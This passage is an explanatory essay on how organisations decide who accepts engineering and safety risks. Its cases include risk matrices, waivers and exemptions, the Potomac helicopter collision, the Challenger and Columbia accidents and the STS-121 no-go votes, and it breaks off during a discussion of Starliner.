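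Defenders reply that a matrix is a tool for sorting risks by who should read the file, and that the reader can then study the analysis behind the rating. On this view, it doesn't matter much that one cell contains very different risks, as long as the same person should read about all of them. NASA's use of matrices fits this defence fairly well, since NASA treats them as one format for reporting risks between levels of management.

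The defence answers Cox's complaint about ranking but not the one about errors, because when a matrix rates risks in the wrong order, the wrong people sign for them. In the example above, the $500 million aircraft goes to the more junior official. Organisations also tend to use the colours for more than sorting. When a high risk appears in red on a monthly chart, the manager has a reason to lower its rating, and changing the estimate is usually easier than changing the design. A matrix is safer if organisations keep the number behind each rating with it, and if senior officials sometimes read files that were rated below their level.

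### Other ways to choose the signer

NASA also holds one person accountable for each acceptance, but unlike the Pentagon, it has no single agency-wide scale that sets who may accept which risks. Each unit agrees with the level above on a "risk acceptance criterion", which determines whether the unit may accept a given risk itself. A unit passes a decision upwards, normally one level at a time, when it lacks the money or the power to deal with the risk. Managers can delegate the work but stay accountable for the decision. Before they accept a safety risk, they must also find that everything practical has been done to reduce it, a requirement that resembles ALARP. If a risk threatens astronauts or pilots, their official spokesperson and their supervisors must also consent.

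This arrangement is more flexible than a fixed matrix, and it is probably harder to get around by splitting a large risk into smaller ones, because the people who set the threshold know the project. But people of quite different rank may end up signing for similar risks on different projects.

Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety risk management order, nobody may accept a high risk. A proposed change that carries one must wait until safeguards reduce the risk to medium or low. The FAA also rates a catastrophic event as high risk, however unlikely, if a single failure could cause it. The Pentagon's acquisition executives, by contrast, may accept a high risk if they think the mission justifies it.

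Britain's armed forces give this responsibility to commanders. The Ministry of Defence created "duty holders" for military flying after the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The first duty holder is usually the commander of an air station, the next is a more senior operational commander, and the last is the head of the service. Each is personally answerable for what the ministry calls "risk to life", and must stop the flying if that risk is not both tolerable and ALARP. A duty holder who can't reduce a risk enough refers it to the next level.

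A duty holder remains responsible for as long as the flying continues, whereas an American acceptance authority signs at particular points in a programme. Duty holders also command the people who would die in an accident, which ought to make them take the risk seriously. But they have missions to fly, and may be as reluctant to ground aircraft as a procurement official is to delay them.

The US government has a comparable official for computer security, the "authorising official", who must sign an authorisation to operate before an agency may run an information system. This official reads the system's security plan, an assessment of its safeguards and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. By signing, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country. The authorisation may carry conditions and traditionally lasts at most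 three years, though agencies can replace the fixed term with continuous monitoring. At NASA, the chief information officer approves the appointment of each authorising official.

Attackers choose when to strike, so past frequencies may be little help in predicting the next attack. NASA therefore recommends estimating a "conditional likelihood", the chance of harm assuming that a certain kind of attacker is already trying. An official can use that figure to compare defences, but it doesn't measure the overall risk. So for deliberate threats, a rule that matches the signer's rank to the size of the risk depends partly on a guess about that size.

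### The route along the Potomac

All these arrangements depend on someone entering the hazard into the system. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying down the Potomac River hit an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigated the collision. She told Congress that the helicopter was on Route 4, a published path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). A jet descending normally towards runway 33 would pass only about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at that ceiling over the shoreline, and closer to one farther out over the water. The two aircraft collided at about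 278 feet.

The FAA publishes the helicopter routes, runs the control tower, and had extensive data on close calls. AIN (2025) reported 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial operations in that period. An event counted if the aircraft came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which isn't always dangerous. But in 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

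An automated FAA system for spotting risky traffic also produced 874 reports on the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported many close calls. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Usually nobody had, because a helicopter crew could legally take responsibility for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. According to the FAA's own risk management order, judgement has a larger margin of error than measurement. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said the data "wasn't effectively analyzed", according to WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route along Potomac* (2025).

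An FAA order made the directors of its regional service areas responsible for approving helicopter routes and reviewing the charts every year. The agency could not produce a record of any annual review of the Washington chart, and the NTSB found no evidence that the reviews had taken place. The NTSB believes they would have been an opportunity to notice the danger. But even a conscientious director might have approved the route, because the directors were responsible for the chart rather than for the risk of a collision. The order told them to check whether the chart was accurate and still useful, and its advice on altitudes concerned the turbulent air behind large aircraft. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to add vertical separation from landing and take-off paths to the criteria.

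The controllers had seen the problem. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group from the tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Their superiors did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group later asked for a "hot spot" warning on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because hot spots are for charts of ground traffic. The tower had 13 managers between 2013 and the hearing in the summer of 2025, according to The Air Current (2025), so few can have stayed long enough to pursue the matter.

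At that hearing, FAA officials testified that people who used the airspace had identified the conflict between Route 4 and the runway before the accident. The agency had been told that it couldn't change the route without affecting government and security missions. That may have been a good reason to keep the route, but a formal procedure would have required somebody to write it down, compare it with an estimate of the risk, and sign. Instead, the objection ended the discussion, and the route stayed as it had been since 1991.

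Meanwhile, each group relied on a safeguard that belonged to somebody else:

- FAA chart officials said they had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart.
- Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that the published altitudes did exactly that.
- Controllers trusted helicopter crews to have an aeroplane in sight when they said so, but one Army instructor admitted to sometimes answering before seeing distant traffic.
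- Of four pilots interviewed from the airline that operated the jet, two had never heard of the helicopter routes.

An Army officer also testified that pilots could reasonably expect an altitude error of 50 or 70 feet not to be catastrophic. On Route 4, an error of that size could use up nearly all the separation.

If the FAA had used the Pentagon's procedure, this hazard would have needed a senior signature. A collision with an airliner is catastrophic, and after 85 very close passes in 39 months it would have been hard to call one improbable. The risk would have been rated at least serious, so the Army would have had to concur as the users' representative, though nobody in that procedure represents the airline's passengers. The officials might still have accepted the risk, but they would have had to explain why they would not close that stretch of the route whenever aircraft were using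 runway 33. Few flights landed there, so the closures would have caused fairly little disruption. The NTSB recommended that restriction six weeks after the accident, and within days the FAA went further and removed the stretch from its charts.

The tower had also stopped recording a smaller decision. Until 2023, supervisors who combined the jobs of controlling helicopters and controlling aeroplanes had to log the time and the reason. On the night of the accident, one controller was doing both jobs although enough staff were present to separate them. The NTSB concluded that without the log, supervisors were less likely to think about the risk of combining the jobs. This inference is plausible, but nobody measured the supervisors' behaviour before and after the change.

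The NTSB's finding of probable cause, in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route and act on recommendations. The NTSB also blames the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the overloaded tower and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The contributing factors include the FAA's failure to follow its own safety management system, which should have led to changes based on risks "known to management". The finding identifies organisations but no individual manager. After the accident, the FAA reassigned managers at the tower, where staff had been asking for changes. At the hearing, Homendy accused the agency of having "transferred people out instead of taking ownership".

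The FAA announced in December 2025 that it would replace its separate safety management systems with one for the whole agency. It has been slower to agree on particular safeguards. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reported in September that the NTSB had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations. Among other things, the FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the aircraft around them. Homendy said the system could have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so the FAA still decides whether airliners may fly without ADS-B In.

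## Waivers and exemptions: permission to proceed without meeting a requirement

The helicopter route along the Potomac broke no rule, so nobody had to ask permission to keep it. When a project does fall short of a written requirement, someone has to request a waiver, which aviation and nuclear regulators usually call an exemption. Organisations need waivers because rule-writers can't foresee every case. But waivers also let NASA launch the space shuttle Challenger with a type of joint that one of its engineers had called unacceptable eight years earlier.

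### What a request contains

NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) lists ten things that a request must include:

- the requirement,
- the proposed departure from it,
- the reasons why complying is impossible or undesirable,
- the change in risk to the public, the workforce, valuable property and the environment,
- the change in risk to the crew and the mission,
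- confirmation that the waiver would not conflict with federal law or higher-level rules,
- whether and when the project will comply,
- other measures for managing the risk,
- the findings of the project's independent safety official,
- where people could be hurt, the formal agreement of those at risk or their representatives.

NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) contains the waiver form, on which the requester also states how long the waiver must last, as specifically as possible, and whether it covers one item or a whole fleet.

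Two people sign the waiver request at the end. A safety official, who can't accept the risk, approves it as consistent with NASA policy. A manager senior to the requester then accepts the risk, but can't waive a rule without the safety official's approval.

### Alternatives to a waiver

The imaginary drone company from the first section has a battery case that should contain a fire for five minutes but holds for only three. The company could ask for a waiver, but it has other options.

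A drone maker whose battery case doesn't comply could add a device that sprays the battery and puts out a fire within two minutes, then argue that the drone is as safe as one with a compliant case. Aviation regulators call this a finding of an equivalent level of safety. Under fuel-tank rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, an FAA office may approve a design that misses some provisions if other factors compensate for them. In principle nobody accepts any extra risk, but the comparison can be difficult because the spraying device could jam, while a thick case has no moving parts.

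A new technology may have no requirement to waive. When existing standards don't adequately cover a novel feature of an aircraft, the FAA writes "special conditions", extra standards meant to make the aircraft as safe as the regulations would, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The FAA did this in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Two of the batteries still overheated in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the US 787 fleet.

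The company might also claim that the requirement doesn't apply to its drones. NASA's *Waiver Process*, a set of slides for staff, allows this claim only when a requirement is irrelevant or impossible to apply, and rules out reasons such as "I don't like it" and "I missed it".

Finally, the company could change its rule to three minutes for every drone. If it keeps requesting the same waiver, it should probably either change the rule or stop flying. In both cases, the people who wrote the rule should be involved. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* require whoever set a requirement to agree to any waiver of it, because they best understand why it exists.

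### The legal tests

According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, a company that wants an exemption from an aviation rule must explain why granting it would benefit the public, and why it would either not adversely affect safety or provide at least as much safety as the rule. *Filing a petition for waiver*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a similar test for launch companies. They must normally apply 60 days ahead and explain why the waiver is in the public interest and will not jeopardise public safety, property or national security.

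The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can grant an exemption that makes a plant somewhat less safe, as long as the risk is not "undue". But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific exemptions*, it will consider one only if at least one of six special circumstances is present:

- The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
- Applying the rule would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
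- Compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or far more than similar companies pay.
- The exemption brings a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
- The exemption is temporary and the company has tried in good faith to comply.
- The NRC did not consider some other important circumstance when it adopted the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

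Only one of these requires the exemption to be temporary, so a plant can get a permanent exemption on the grounds that compliance is unusually expensive. The FAA's test is stricter as written, but it gives companies a reason to describe a small increase in risk as no increase. Under NASA's procedure, a manager can admit that the risk has gone up and accept it.

The NRC can also leave a requirement in place but agree not to enforce it for a short time. It uses this "enforcement discretion" mainly when a minor equipment problem would otherwise force a reactor to shut down, since an abrupt shutdown carries some risk.

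### The seal without a backup

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup to the first. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how NASA and Thiokol came to accept more and more damage to the rings.

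In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened when it should have closed, which could let the second ring lose contact with the metal. In October of that year, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted more memos in 1978 and 1979, and investigators found no reply to them.

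NASA classified shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup. NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. After more tests, Marshall moved the joint to category 1, for parts with no backup, on 17 December 1982.

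The joint now violated a 1977 requirement that such systems be able to survive a failure, so the shuttle programme needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before Challenger's first flight. Two other officials said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

A Thiokol engineer had written the justification for flying with one working ring. He pointed out that the Titan III rocket had flown successfully with single rings. On the Titan, however, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the hot gas away from the ring. He also cited a test as evidence that the second ring would stay in place, although NASA had reclassified the joint because it might not. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme and approved the waiver before Weeks did, told the Rogers Commission he had assumed that both rings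 would work most of the time. He had therefore accepted a smaller risk than the one in the official classification.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches, and nobody reported it to the top-level review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall decided, based on that margin of 0.005 inches, that the problem need not delay any launches.

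NASA's own leak test was making joint damage more common. Technicians checked the rings by blowing air into each joint, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure, the proportion of flights with damage in the booster nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA kept the stronger test because a weaker one could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

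In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and soot got past the first ring in two of the case joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, and its recommendation was to "accept risk". The presentation to NASA's top-level review did not mention temperature. It called the damage acceptable partly because of "redundancy", two years after NASA had officially decided that the joint had none.

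That June, inspectors found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed on an April flight. Erosion had removed 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had begun on the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which should have stopped flights until engineers fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's last. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the level above about such constraints, but the Rogers Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, nor Jesse Moore, who chaired the top-level review, knew of this one.

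Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not also put a constraint on the joints between cases, since a similar calculation had just failed. He answered that the older, weaker leak test had probably missed a defective ring, and that the stronger test would have caught it. This explanation was plausible but did not address the effect of cold. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

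### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's launch. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Someone on the call objected that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that an earlier cold flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

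Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, asked the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had told Marshall's director about Thiokol's concerns earlier that evening but decided not to take them to Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager. The next day hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

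Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, recalled that the forecast was far below the temperatures for which the company had qualified the motor. Nobody wrote a waiver to launch in such cold. If one had been required, the burden would have been on whoever wanted to launch to argue that it was safe.

The engineers could also have made a stronger case from data that NASA and Thiokol mostly already had. The discussion centred on two flights, but the Rogers Commission's table of every flight shows a clearer pattern. NASA had flown 15 missions since strengthening the leak test on the joints between cases. Six of them had erosion, soot or heat marks in those joints, including all four with joints colder than 65°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in 91. (The last cold flight had launched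 only 16 days earlier, so its results may not have been available. Without it, the chance is one in 36.)

### Broken rules or normal practice?

The Rogers Commission blamed the launch decision partly on poor communication and on a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior officials. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission thought the managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to warn their superiors or act promptly. The Commission described the 1983 waiver as a way "to avoid the obligations" of the 1977 requirement.

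The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules. The shuttle had hundreds of parts without a backup, and NASA normally flew them under a waiver with a written justification. She called what went wrong the "normalization of deviance". Each time the damage exceeded expectations, engineers investigated, found an explanation and widened their idea of what was normal. The people who objected at the end had also taken part in this. Boisjoly himself testified that one set of test results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

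NASA mainly needed better reporting and more candid managers if the Commission was right, but on Vaughan's account, careful and honest people could repeat the mistake while following every procedure.

Vaughan's account fits the 1983 waiver and the growing tolerance of erosion well. It fits the launch constraint less well, because NASA's rules required Marshall to report the constraint to the level above. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight. Vaughan's account still has some support here, because NASA had relaxed its reporting rules. Before 1983, the Commission noted, project offices had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the level above.

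### A reactor, an airliner and a rocket

Regulators have the advantage of not working for the project, but they still face pressure to let it continue, as the NRC did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, after cracked nozzles were found in the reactor lids of other plants, the NRC asked for inspections by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its spring refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February after the company offered precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

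In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the shutdown date. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same burden. The NRC never granted a formal exemption, so nobody had to show that a special circumstance applied.

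Boeing made a more orderly request in late 2023, when it asked the FAA for an exemption so that it could certify a new version of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7, with a flaw while it designed a repair. The system that keeps ice off the 737 MAX's engine inlets could overheat them if it ran for more than five minutes in dry air, and pieces might then break off and hit the fuselage. Boeing proposed that the exemption end in May 2026. Until then, it would rely on an instruction to pilots to turn the system off in time, which is the weakest kind of compensating measure.

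On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident drew attention to the petition, although it had nothing to do with the engines. Senator Tammy Duckworth urged the FAA to refuse the petition, and Boeing withdrew it on 29 January. The exemption process had exposed the risk on an aircraft that was not yet carrying passengers, but it did not address the hundreds of MAX 8s and MAX 9s already in service with the same flaw and the same five-minute limit, which continued to fly.

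In December 2020, the FAA refused SpaceX a waiver to fly a prototype of its Starship rocket from the Texas coast. In some weather, the shock wave from an explosion can break windows miles away, and the predicted risk to the public exceeded the legal limit. SpaceX launched anyway, and the prototype exploded on landing without hurting anyone. The FAA made the company investigate its own conduct and suspended tests that could affect the public until it had approved corrective measures. The next prototype flew eight weeks after the first, and SpaceX paid no fine. A company in a hurry may well decide to ignore a refusal if the only consequence is a delay of a few weeks.

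### Why waivers accumulate

The 1983 waiver for the booster joint was still in force when Challenger was lost. When a waiver has no end date, a project can keep it by doing nothing. An expiry date forces somebody to look at the evidence again, but this is not enough by itself. Each of Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint covered only one flight, and he issued another each time. Requiring a more senior person to approve each successive renewal would probably help. NASA puts expiry dates on its own rules, and its directive on waivers lapses on 21 December 2026 unless the agency renews it.

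Success also makes renewal easier, although it may be weak evidence of low risk. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, there would have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Burn damage to a part that should have had none was better evidence, but managers compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original expectation.

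Finally, people usually judge waivers one at a time. An official who approves a slightly weak seal may not know that a colleague has approved a less reliable sensor nearby. NASA centers now send headquarters a copy of each waiver decision, which makes a running total possible, but someone still has to calculate it.

NASA made a larger change after it lost Columbia in 2003. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that independent engineers, whom the project does not pay, now decide whether to waive the technical requirements they are responsible for. A project manager can accept their decision, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request. The rule that the people at risk must agree to take the risk is also an improvement. John Young, who led the astronaut office at the time of the Challenger accident, called the booster joint that failed "the secret seal" because no one he knew had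 heard of the problem.

### Replacing exemptions with flexible rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to make exemptions less common. It wrote most of its reactor rules for large water-cooled plants, so companies with other designs have needed many exemptions. According to an NRC letter (2024), one aim of Part 53, its new rules for reactors of any type, is to reduce the number of exemption requests. Part 53 is now in force, and it keeps the old test of undue risk and special circumstances for companies that still need an exemption (Code of Federal Regulations).

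In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed going further. Companies could depart from the NRC's general design criteria, its basic requirements for a reactor, without an exemption. They could also propose their own alternatives to many fixed limits, such as those on temperature and pressure. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which covers much else, would save it and the industry $1.86 billion. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear". The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that another NRC official, Mike Franovich, said the goal was to avoid regulating by exemption.

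When most applicants need the same exemption, the rule is probably wrong, and writing a better one is more honest than waiving it every time. But a company that applies for an exemption has to identify the requirement it can't meet and show that its case is special. Under the proposal, it could justify a departure inside a much longer licence application, where outsiders would find departures harder to notice and count. Departures could then become more common even as exemptions fell. The NRC could avoid this by publishing a list of the departures it accepts for each reactor, with the reasons.

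Launch rules may loosen too. An August 2025 executive order directed the transportation secretary to reconsider the FAA's launch and re-entry regulations and amend or rescind them where appropriate. The nuclear changes are closer to completion. In July, Nieh expected the NRC's commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

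## Readiness reviews, independent engineers and recorded dissent

A waiver covers only one requirement, so before a launch somebody also has to review all the remaining risks together and decide whether to proceed. NASA does this at a flight readiness review, a formal meeting two or three weeks before a crewed launch. Since the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA has also relied on engineers outside the project to speak up at these meetings, and has given them a procedure for objecting.

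### How a review works

The office responsible for each part of the mission first checks its own work. For a shuttle flight, one office was responsible for the external fuel tank, another for the engines, and the launch director for preparations at the pad. Specialists also separately reviewed particular dangers, such as debris falling from the tank. Each office then told the full board whether its part was ready and what work or risk remained open.

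These open items take up much of the meeting. NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), the transcript of a press conference after one review, gives examples. Engineers had run 678 million stress cases to check that a cable reel in the cargo bay would survive landing, but had not finished the paperwork. Some fasteners near an emergency cable cutter were the wrong length, but tests showed the cutter would still work.

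At the end, the chair asks each board member for a "go" or "no-go". That review had about 20 voters according to Kestenbaum (2006), or 25 according to the Sun Journal, in a room that held 250 people. The members then sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness. Their votes are advisory, so a single no-go doesn't stop a launch. The chair, who for shuttle flights was the head of space operations, makes the decision, but a large enough problem goes to NASA's administrator.

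### Foam before Columbia

A review board can do little about something that managers no longer call a danger. The space shuttle's specification did not allow debris to fall from the external tank and hit the orbiter, but insulating foam came off the tank on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had gradually come to see the damage as something to repair between flights.

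In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off Atlantis's external tank and struck one of its boosters. Managers had classed earlier foam losses from that part of the tank as "in-flight anomalies", which engineers had to resolve before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study, and two more shuttles flew before it was finished, the second of which was Columbia. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, recounts that 1.67 pounds of foam broke away 82 seconds after Columbia's liftoff and knocked a hole in its left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people aboard.

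While Columbia was in orbit, managers declined to get pictures of the wing. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides, gives this as an example of production pressure drawing attention away from safety. Safety staff could speak up, but they were badly placed to object because the programme they were checking funded many of them. It could decide how many to pay for and what they studied.

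### Engineers the project does not pay

NASA has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who cover all its space flight projects and also rule on waivers. The roles date from the Columbia investigation. The administrator delegates the authority to three senior officials, who delegate it to people below them.

A project's chief engineer, for example, works with the project manager every day. But NASA pays the engineer from a separate budget, and engineering managers from outside the project at the NASA centre sign the engineer's performance appraisal.

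The underlying principle is that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". NASA relaxed this slightly in 2007 by letting some people serve as both a project's technical authority and its systems engineering manager, with the project manager's agreement. It then had to bar them from making certain decisions about requirements unless another independent engineer concurred.

Technical authorities have a binding say over waivers but only advise on other decisions, including whether to launch. A board member who dislikes a decision can agree to it anyway, disagree but fully support it, or dissent formally. To dissent formally, a member must believe that changing the decision would be good for NASA and that the decision is important enough for senior managers to review, and must ask for the dissent to be recorded. The dispute then moves up one level at a time, as far as the administrator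 if necessary.

NASA lets a manager proceed "at risk" while a dispute continues, as long as the next level up knows beforehand. This is reasonable for a design that engineers can still change, but an appeal against a launch is useless after liftoff. In an extreme case, the safety chief can suspend an operation.

### Two no-go votes

In June 2006, the year before NASA issued those slides, its chief engineer and safety chief both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121.

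The dispute was again about foam. On the first flight after Columbia's, in July 2005, a one-pound piece broke off a wind deflector on the tank. NASA removed the deflectors, and its engineers then worried most about the "ice-frost ramps", foam coverings on 37 brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. A new design failed in a wind tunnel test. SpaceNews reported that NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, chose in April 2006 to fly with the old ramps while engineers looked for a better design.

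The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that one of these could destroy the shuttle if it came off at the worst moment and hit the worst place. NASA's engineering directorate rated the risk "probable" and "catastrophic", which put it in the unacceptable part of the matrix. According to Harwood, no shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category.

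Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, supported the rating. He explained that it meant he could not accept the risk "by himself", so senior managers had to decide. He also recommended going ahead with a limited number of flights.

At the review, Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted no-go because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. A printed statement above the certificate's signature line said that the signer was "go for flight". Both men wrote on the certificate by hand that they were no-go but did not object to the launch. At the press conference, a reporter asked Griffin to explain this in plain terms.

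O'Connor explained that he thought the risk was too large for the shuttle programme to accept, but that the administrator could accept it on behalf of NASA. He would normally have had to appeal to get the decision to that level, but Griffin, who would have heard the appeal, had attended the review and formally accepted the risk there. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) added that they expected the crew to return safely and that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

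Griffin gave reporters three main reasons for going ahead:

- Falling foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. If it damaged the heat protection, the crew could shelter on the space station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA could launch a rescue shuttle 51 days after Discovery's planned launch.
- The shuttle was due to retire in 2010. Waiting would squeeze more of the remaining flights into the last year and increase the pressure to take risks then.
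- The shuttle had flown 114 times without a disaster caused by these ramps, so he did not believe that one was "probable".

The last of these was the weakest. Charles Camarda, an engineer and astronaut who flew on the 2005 mission, later became a prominent critic of NASA. According to his *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), NASA's simulations showed about a 1 in 100 chance per flight that the ramps would cause a disaster. At that rate, there was a 32% chance of completing 114 flights without such a disaster, so the clean record didn't rule out a risk that high. The chance of at least one disaster in the next 16 flights would have been about 15%. Griffin could fairly object to calling 15% "probable", but it was still a large risk.

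His argument about the crew was much better. If the ramps had a 1 in 100 chance of crippling the shuttle, and a rescue had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the ramps would add 1 in 1,000 to the crew's risk of dying. The shuttle had already lost two crews in 114 flights. But the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, which O'Connor acknowledged there would be no time to change, so NASA would have had to take the same risk again with lives already at stake.

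The two votes also understate the opposition, because the poll counted only members of the board. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a review panel had also objected, and that engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center expected the ramps to shed foam four times on this flight.

### Was it a good decision?

Discovery took off on 4 July 2006 and landed safely thirteen days later, but one safe flight is almost no evidence that Griffin was right. Suppose an observer had thought the chance of losing the shuttle was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After the flight, the observer should have lowered the probability that it was 1 in 100 from 50% to 49.75%.

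The foam loss on Camarda's own flight is better evidence. He recalls that NASA had put the risk from the wind deflectors at 1 in 10,000 before the flight. He writes that ramp foam then came off and just missed the left wing, and he counts the flight as a near miss. If he is right, NASA had reason to distrust its estimates even when they were reassuring.

Griffin's decision still looks defensible given what he knew, mainly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. It is also the clearest example in NASA's history of someone openly accepting a known risk. Griffin, who had the authority to accept it, gave reporters his reasons the same day, and his two senior technical advisers put their disagreement in writing. The main weakness was the lack of a firm end date. Griffin spoke of flying "a few" times with the old ramps, and such an acceptance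 can easily stay in force after the reasons for it no longer hold, as the waiver for Challenger's booster joint did.

### Starliner

The debate over Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 went much worse. Starliner took Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore to the space station that June on a test flight planned to last eight days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of them, and the capsule docked.

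Thrusters had also failed on both earlier, uncrewed flights. NASA's investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, found that the agency had accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Somebody had accepted the risk, as the rules require, but based on a description that understated the danger.

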